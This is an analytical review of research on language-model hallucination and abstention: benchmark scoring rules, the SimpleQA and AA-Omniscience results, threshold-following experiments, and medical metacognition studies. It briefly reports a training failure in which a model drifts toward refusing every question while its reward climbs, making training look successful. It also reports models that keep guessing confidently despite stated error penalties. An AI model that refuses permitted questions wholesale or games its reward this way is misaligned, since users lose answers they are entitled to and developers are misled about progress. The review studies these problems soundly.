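How much guessing helps depends on the question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess on a multiple-choice question has a positive expected score, which is 0.25 with four options. On an open question, a model gains little by guessing unless it has some information about the answer. A random guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 attempts. GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of accuracy on SimpleQA by guessing, while its error rate rose by 56 points.

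Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring is among ten benchmarks featured on four leaderboards in mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave essentially no credit for saying "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

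### Hidden and stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. To test the idea, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the replies.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. This check would probably have caught the three different birthdays, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

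From the published scores for hidden scoring, we can work out how often each model was right, was wrong or abstained. GPT-5 scored 0.49 with no penalty and 0.05 with a penalty of 1 per error. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, so GPT-5 was right on 49% of questions, was wrong on 44% and abstained on 7%. The percentages below come from rounded scores and may be off by about a point.

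| Model, hidden scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

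The team then added the scoring rule to each question. They worded it as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. For example, 75% credit corresponds to a penalty of 3. When there was no penalty, they told the model in the prompt never to abstain. The next table gives net points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Hidden, penalty 0 | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
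|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the scoring was stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stated rules give developers a consistent reason to adopt the check. But at penalty 0 they had the model pick the better of its two answers when the two disagreed, instead of abstaining. The improvement there is therefore not evidence about abstention, and developers could use this method under hidden scoring too. The check also raised scores when the penalty of 1 was hidden. Abstention is worthwhile mainly because of the penalty, whether or not the model is told about it.

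Stating the rule makes the comparison between models fairer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of questions correctly when given only the question but 46% when told not to abstain, so the first figure understated how many it could answer. Stating the rule also helped models avoid errors. Without the check, Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 2 to 22 when the prompt stated the rule, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18.

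The models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, in all cases but one, yet they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The same result could occur if a model's confidence were reasonable but the model did not compare it with the stated threshold. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but researchers have tried to do so in other experiments.

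### Do models follow a stated penalty?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for errors from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that they should have answered only if nearly certain. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

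Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash improved from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. The models' stated confidence, though too high, therefore contained useful information that they were not using. But all ten scores remained below zero, so better decisions alone would not have made these models worth consulting at such penalties.

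It is unclear why abstention barely changed here but rose in the *Nature* experiment. The ten models here included none of the four *Nature* models, and most of Wang and colleagues' questions require working something out rather than recalling a fact. Models may abstain more readily when they can't recall a date than when they can't solve a problem. The prompts also differed, since Wang and colleagues stated a penalty for errors and Kalai and colleagues stated a reward for abstaining. However, Kalai and colleagues report similar performance in a small additional test with penalties.

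Results from *I-CALM* suggest that rewarding abstention has more influence than penalizing errors. Its prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. The model must also state its confidence, and the prompt lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstains, it still has to give its best guess, so the researchers can tell whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

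The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The last two columns show scores calculated from the published rates using the 1, −1 and 0.4 point rule.

| Model | Answered, *I-CALM* prompt | Wrong among answers, plain question | Wrong among answers, *I-CALM* prompt | Average points, plain question | Average points, *I-CALM* prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
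| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53% | 36% | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44% | 32% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68% | 52% | −0.34 | 0.21 |

The prompt greatly improved all three scores, yet always replying "I don't know" would have earned 0.40. The models thus fell short in the same way as the larger models in the *Nature* experiment. (The appendix to *I-CALM* lists the model it calls GPT-5 mini under the identifier for GPT-5.5 and does not explain this, so it is uncertain which model the researchers tested.)

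The point rule, the request for a confidence number and the principles each contributed to the prompt's effect. Without the point rule, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence number, it answered only 25% and was worse at abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong. Simply keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini at the same coverage, but worse for the other two models. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the full prompt barely reduced GPT-5 mini's error rate among answered questions, from 87.3% to 87.1%.

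The researchers also tried extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of would-be errors that GPT-5 mini withheld barely changed, from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. At that reward, abstaining is always the better choice, but the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

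Models can also abstain too much. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions under several point rules, including 4 or 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under these two rules, answering breaks even with refusing at a 20% or 11% chance of being right. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing always has a higher expected score than refusing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes the findings as mixed, with leading models refusing more as penalties grew but not maximizing their scores. Moon also reports that Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer above 10% confidence.

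### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon tested the exact wording from the *Nature* experiment on open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rates on 500 trivia questions were as follows:

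| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect on abstention, but the value of the threshold had almost none. With the line, the models abstained as often at a 50% threshold as at 90%, although the rule calls for fewer abstentions at 50%. Testing only that prompt at 90% would have missed this and made the models look very cautious. Without the line, raising the threshold even reduced abstention slightly. Some versions declined questions at a low threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

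Moon then showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model did not have to estimate its own confidence. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037, so they failed at the decision even when given a probability. However, some models also relied on their own opinion of the answer, so the test did not fully separate the decision from the models' own confidence. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the supplied probabilities, but their abstention on ordinary questions still changed little with the threshold.

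Better decisions about when to answer were again of limited help. Moon converted each model's P(True) into a calibrated probability and had the model answer only when that probability exceeded the threshold. At 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, and the method clearly beat the models' own choices with the added line. At 75%, there was no clear difference. When the conversion used TriviaQA and the test used PopQA, the method scored below always abstaining at 75%. The component that Terven and colleagues trained had also scored below always abstaining on a second set of questions.

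These experiments show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following a rule. A useful test also needs to vary the threshold and check which answers the model withholds. The experiments do not overturn the *Nature* result, since Moon tested much smaller models than Kalai and colleagues did. One of those smaller models, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero at the 75% threshold.

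### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

The survey of scoring rules supports part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Developers publish results on these benchmarks, nearly all of which reward guessing. If developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, they will tend to favor models that guess.

The experiment does not test whether this has happened, because it changes the prompts and answering methods of finished models and doesn't train or select any model under a different scoring rule. A direct test would compare how two otherwise similar models answer ordinary questions, after one was judged by accuracy during development and the other with error penalties. Without such a test, we cannot tell how much of the guessing comes from benchmark scores and how much from other parts of training, such as rewards for replies that sound confident.

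Some of the paper's own results suggest that benchmark scores are not decisive. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the bare SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third, although both came out while most benchmarks still favored guessing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Accuracy scores probably push developers towards guessing, but developers can resist that pressure. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which made GPT-5-mini.)

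Changing the scores would not necessarily produce good abstention either. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when developers use an error penalty directly as a training reward. They find that the model drifts towards refusing every question under certain conditions, one of which is that answering everything loses points on average. Its average reward rises towards zero as it does so, which makes training appear to be working. One common way of normalizing rewards also turns every penalty into an effective penalty of 1, which trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

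Moon instead trained models on examples of the right decision. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained at thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more permissive threshold of 30%, which was not used in training. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. For both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions answered at a threshold of 75% to over 90%. This was one training recipe on a small model, but a developer would want to test for failures like these before relying on learned abstention.

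Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow stated rules in tests and still guess when a user asks a question without stating any. Hidden penalties test this ordinary behavior. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), for example, scores products that look up documents before answering, and applies a penalty of 4 for each error without telling the products about it. But a hidden penalty builds in one view of how bad errors are. A product designed for casual questions might score lower than a more cautious one because its makers chose a lower confidence threshold, even if it was equally good at recognizing its mistakes.

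## AA-Omniscience: the most accurate models and the most restrained ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark takes off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, unlike the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Its leaderboard shows both how much models know and how often they answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Models that lead on one measure usually don't lead on the other.

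### Questions and grades

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. The team also tested models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

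Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are instructed to give just the answer and told that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. The prompt does not mention the one-point penalty, so a model cannot work out from it that answering raises its expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it does not know the answer, the reply counts as not attempted even if it includes a guess. In one of the grader's examples, a model replies that it does not know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted even though Ginet is the correct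 answer.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The two main measures besides accuracy are

Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and abstains on 25, its net score is 30 and its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%.

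A model with accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *h* gets a share *h*(1 − *A*) of all questions wrong, so any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as well calibrated, but they do not collect confidence figures, so AA-Omniscience measures abstention rather than calibration in the usual sense.

### The launch results

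The table shows four of the 36 models tested for the November 2025 launch. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Most figures in the last three columns are calculated from the first two columns, and the final column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score | Right, of answers given |
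|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

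Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, less than a third of GPT-5's. But only about 42% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Haiku's answers were no more trustworthy because, although it abstained far more often, it also knew far less. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, so a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the share of given answers that are right.

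Artificial Analysis announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when given a difficult question. How far this applies to ordinary use depends on the mix of questions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a net score of 40. If the test makers drop 40 of the questions it got right, its net score falls to zero and its accuracy to 33%. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate therefore has an advantage over the net score when test makers filter out easy questions, as they did here.

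The rankings also differed by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and science. Someone choosing a model for legal work would learn more from the law ranking than from the overall one.

### Results in 2026

The best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 on 4 March 2026 and 43 on 18 August. Part of the second rise may come from the grading, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reports slightly higher scores after it improved the grading of several tests that month, including AA-Omniscience.

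In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. By 1 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on v1.1 for accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for net score.

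| Model and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, March | 56% | 90% | 40% | 16 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 46% | 60% | 32% | 14 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5, August | 65% | 63% | 22% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5, August | 61% | 62% | 24% | 37 | 72% |
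| Claude Fable 5.1, November (v1.1) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November (v1.1) | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 93% |

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the accuracy follows from its net score and hallucination rate: (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 is about 0.59. For the other six, the hallucination rate follows from accuracy and net score. (The leaderboard lists the two Fable models with a "fallback", which suggests that another model answers some questions in their place.)

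Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader in March, and Fable 5, the leader in August, each got about 22% of questions wrong. Fable 5 scored higher because it answered another 10% of the questions correctly. Judging by the totals, Gemini 3.1 Pro had left almost all of these unanswered or answered them only in part. Carbon took the lead in November because it got about 17 fewer questions in every 100 wrong than its main rival, Fable 5.1, although it also got about 9 fewer right.

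Claude Opus 5.5 came second in November with a net score of 48. With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each net score a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. That could explain Opus 5.5's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1, but not Carbon's 8-point lead over the same model.

Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was no higher than 46, and its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It must have abstained or given a partial answer on at least about half of the questions.

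### Accuracy and hallucination rate across models

Jackson and colleagues found that the most accurate models did not have the lowest hallucination rates, which suggests that knowing more does not help models recognise what they don't know. When they sorted models by high or low accuracy and high or low reliability, they found models in all four groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, were among the ten most accurate but guessed often.

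The paper gives no correlation coefficient. Among the nine models in the two tables that were tested on the original version of the benchmark, the correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate is 0.56, so the more accurate models tended to guess more. But the correlation falls to 0.09 without Claude 4.5 Haiku. Most of the nine are in the tables because they led on some measure, so they are a poor sample of models in general. The safest reading is that we can infer very little about a model's hallucination rate from its accuracy.

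Larger models tend to be more accurate. In March, Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 27 billion parameters had accuracies of 0.9%, 3.6%, 7.8% and 12.5%. Jackson and colleagues found the same clear trend among models with published weights, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lowest. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has 9 billion parameters, also had a higher net score than other models of its size and some larger ones.

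Hallucination rates are also hard to compare across models with different accuracy, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The more a model knows, the harder the questions that remain. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 40 out of the 70 it didn't get right, or 57%. Now suppose it learns 20 more facts.

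- If they are answers it used to get wrong, it has 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions, and its rate falls to 40%.
- If they are answers it used to withhold, it has 50 right, 40 wrong and 10 abstentions, and its rate rises to 80%.

In both cases the model responds just as it did before to the questions it still can't answer. Its net score rises from −10 to 30 in one case and to 10 in the other.

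Comparing models with equal accuracy largely avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered about 55% of the questions correctly, but the older model was wrong on 40% and the newer one on 22%. Google therefore cut errors by nearly half between versions with almost no drop in correct answers. If the two models knew the same facts, nearly all of the answers the newer one withheld would have been wrong. But the newer model may have known more and withheld some of it, which the totals would not show.

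Harder leftover questions can't explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Carbon either. Both models were asked the same questions, and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to nearly five times as many of them.

### A perfect rate for refusing everything

A model that refuses to answer any question has a hallucination rate of zero. In August, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters. Two other models of that size, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, had accuracies of 4% and 7% in March. If MiniCPM5-1B has similar accuracy, it abstains on or only partly answers more than 90% of the questions, and its net score is between 3 and 6, close to 4.8, the highest score at launch.

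(The March leaderboard also listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0%. Neither had an accuracy score there, and Claude 4.1 Opus had been at 48% in November, so the zeros probably stand for missing data.)

The net score handles this case better, since a model that refuses every question earns zero. But Jackson and colleagues note that zero would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. They add that no model at the time came close to refusing every question, as even the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

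Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Instead of the net score, the index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with up to 10 of its 100 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get 5 of these 15 points, slightly more than the 4.9 GPT-5 would have earned with its launch results.

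This formula can also fail to reward knowledge. On the published figures, Fable 5.1 earns about 8.36 of the 15 points. Suppose it learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to abstain on. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, because the same number of errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its total would fall to 8.35. The effect is strongest for models that are already accurate but still make many errors, and it would disappear if the Index counted wrong answers as a share of all questions.

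### The price of an error

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. That suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A different penalty for wrong answers can change the ranking. The table recalculates the November scores, assuming the models would behave the same way whatever the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Refusing everything |
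|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 0 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, so that refusing everything would rank lower. At 0.5, the two November leaders would be too close to separate because the published figures are rounded. A student who uses a model to generate leads and checks each one might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1. For a clinic where one wrong dose outweighs three right ones, Fable 5.1 would be barely better than no model on questions like these, but Carbon would still be useful.

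The assumption of unchanged behaviour matters because the prompt doesn't mention a penalty for errors. Stating the scoring rule helped models avoid errors on SimpleQA, and it might also lead Fable 5.1 to abstain more. AA-Omniscience measures how a model behaves with one mild instruction, and Moon's experiments showed how much abstention can depend on the wording of a prompt.

### Policy and self-knowledge

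A model could have a low hallucination rate because it abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong, or because it abstains often regardless of whether it would be right. Developers can train models to abstain more, and the published totals don't always show which kind of abstention the training produced.

Two models could both have Carbon's results, with 59 of 100 questions right, 5 wrong and 36 unanswered. If they had to answer every question, the first might get 2 of the remaining 36 right and the second 25. Treating answers as high confidence and abstentions as low confidence would then give the first model an AUROC of 0.92 and the second 0.69. They would rank equally on the leaderboard, although the second withholds much more useful knowledge.

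If Carbon had abstained at random, its accuracy on the questions it withheld would match the 93% on those it answered. Its overall accuracy would then be far higher than any other model's on the leaderboard, which is hard to believe. If we assume instead that Carbon would match Fable 5.1's 68% when forced to answer everything, it withheld about 9 right answers and 27 others out of every 100 questions, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Carbon's abstentions are therefore good evidence that it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, though the exact AUROC depends on a guess about what it withheld.

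The same calculation gives Fable 5.1 at most about 0.66, even if every answer it withheld would have been wrong. It abstained on or only partly answered about 10% of the questions and answered 22% incorrectly. But the 0.66 figure reflects only its decisions to answer or abstain. Fable 5.1 may internally rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right, but have a low threshold for giving them. Its developer could then remove many of the errors by raising the threshold. If its ranking is poor, a higher threshold would remove right answers along with the wrong ones.

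To tell these cases apart, Artificial Analysis would need either a confidence figure for each answer or the answers that models withhold. It could get the withheld answers by asking for a best guess whenever a model abstains, as *I-CALM* did, or by telling models never to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues did. The second method would only require changing the prompt and running the 3,000 questions once more.

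## Medical questions: models and physicians judging their own answers

Language models pass the written examinations that physicians take, and researchers have also measured how well physicians judge their own diagnoses. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, leading models make so few mistakes that the testing company Vals AI no longer runs new releases on it. In the final ranking in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), OpenAI's o1 is first with 96.5% and GPT-5.1 is second with 96.4%. Good calibration on a test this easy would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model could achieve it by saying it was 96% sure of every answer.

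### How well physicians judge their own diagnoses

In a much-cited 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test. At each stage the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

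The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read the ratings as percentages, which the physicians may not have intended, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. *Bold and Wrong*, a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, notes that physicians generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases, although they did ask for more reference materials.

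Only two cases were hard, and almost everyone failed them. People are generally overconfident on hard questions, and cases this hard can exaggerate that overconfidence, as the screened questions of Humanity's Last Exam could for models. The small change in confidence between the easier and the harder cases is more informative.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, takes this as a sign that calibration depends on knowledge, because a physician needs the same knowledge to make a diagnosis and to judge it. That may be right, but confidence that stayed near 7 in every case would produce the same pattern, because overconfidence would grow as accuracy fell. Another dermatology study, *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, compared medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists on images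 with biopsy-supported diagnoses. The students were less accurate than the residents but not significantly less confident, and they were the most overconfident group.

Studies of physicians in training also found that confidence varied little with accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, while average confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4. The interns' confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in their accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback raised the percentage for easy cases but not for difficult ones.

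The corresponding figure for internal medicine residents was 3% in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. This figure compares residents with one another, so it shows that the more confident residents were hardly more accurate, but not whether each resident could tell her correct diagnoses from her wrong ones. The residents found the cases they diagnosed correctly less complex and put less effort into them, so they had some information about their likely errors. They made little use of it when deciding whether to look for help, wanting to consult another resource for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating the wish for another resource as low confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.55.

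A survey of 206 anaesthesiology residents in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* had a better result. The residents answered 80.9% of 13 items correctly and marked 64.2% of their answers as confident. They were right on 90.8% of the confident answers and 63.3% of the others, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71. The paper calls the residents underconfident because the share of answers they got right was higher than the share they marked as confident. But a resident who says "confident" only when at least 90% sure would look underconfident by this measure even if perfectly calibrated. The residents chose "I do not know" for only 4.4% of answers, and half the residents made at least one confident error.

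### Missing knowledge and defective questions

A physician can fail to answer a question because she lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer it as written. Only the first case tests whether she knows the limits of her knowledge, but studies of medical models often combine them.

MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues introduced in *Nature Communications* in 2025, includes questions whose right answer is missing from the options and questions with no answer that a model could know. They concluded that language models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own thinking, needed for reliable medical reasoning. According to Nazzal's summary of their result in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), models could do well on standard medical questions and still fail to recognize missing answers, unanswerable questions or gaps in their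 own knowledge.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a preprint from May 2026, reran all 1,373 questions on two OpenAI models. Each model gave an answer, a confidence number and a judgment on whether it needed more information.

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
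| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown or unanswerable items recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better than gpt-4.1-nano on every measure, including AUROC, so its stated confidence contained useful information about its errors, while gpt-4.1-nano's contained very little. gpt-4.1-nano's Brier score was worse than the 0.246 it would have received by stating its accuracy, 56.4%, as its confidence every time. GPT-5.5's Brier score was modestly better than the 0.128 it would have received by always stating its own accuracy.

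With only two models, we can't tell whether size, newer training or something else made the difference. The results also mix sound and defective questions. A model that doesn't notice that the correct answer is missing and confidently picks another option adds to the calibration error, even if it has the relevant medical knowledge. The 2022 Anthropic models had similar difficulty with "none of the above". To measure how well GPT-5.5 recognizes its likely medical errors, we would have to calculate its AUROC on the sound questions alone.

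In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems by preparing four versions of each question. They took questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private question bank, and presented each one both intact and with key details removed, in each case with and without an option to abstain. A model that abstains on an intact question can only be doing so because of its own limits, whereas even an excellent physician might have to abstain when a crucial symptom or test result is missing.

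The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff, then applies it to select a set of answer options for each new question. Here the sets had to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, so a larger set indicates more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain generally enlarged the sets much more than removing key details did. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning improved abstention much.

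Part of the first effect may be mechanical, because an extra option takes some probability away from the others. A set may then have to grow to keep its 90% coverage, even if the model's relative confidence in the original options hasn't changed. The weak effect of removing details is more worrying, because it suggests that models were nearly as confident without facts that a physician would need. But GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove, and the remaining text may sometimes have been enough to answer the question. The MedQA questions are also public and may have been in the models' training data.

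In Nazzal's own experiment, gpt-4.1-nano was more sensitive to evidence. The experiment used 45 invented patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or depression, with clear, conflicting or missing information. Each case was presented with three prompts. On cases with a definite answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident. Its AUROC was 0.876. Its confidence was lowest on ambiguous cases with missing information, and it correctly indicated that it needed more information on every ambiguous case.

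But the model made only seven errors in 108 trials, so the AUROC could change a great deal with a few different patients. Five of the errors came from the nine trials in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. In those nine trials, the model was right 44% of the time but 73% confident. This overconfidence does not show in the overall average. Nazzal also found, in an exploratory comparison, that newer or nominally stronger GPT models did not necessarily have better discrimination.

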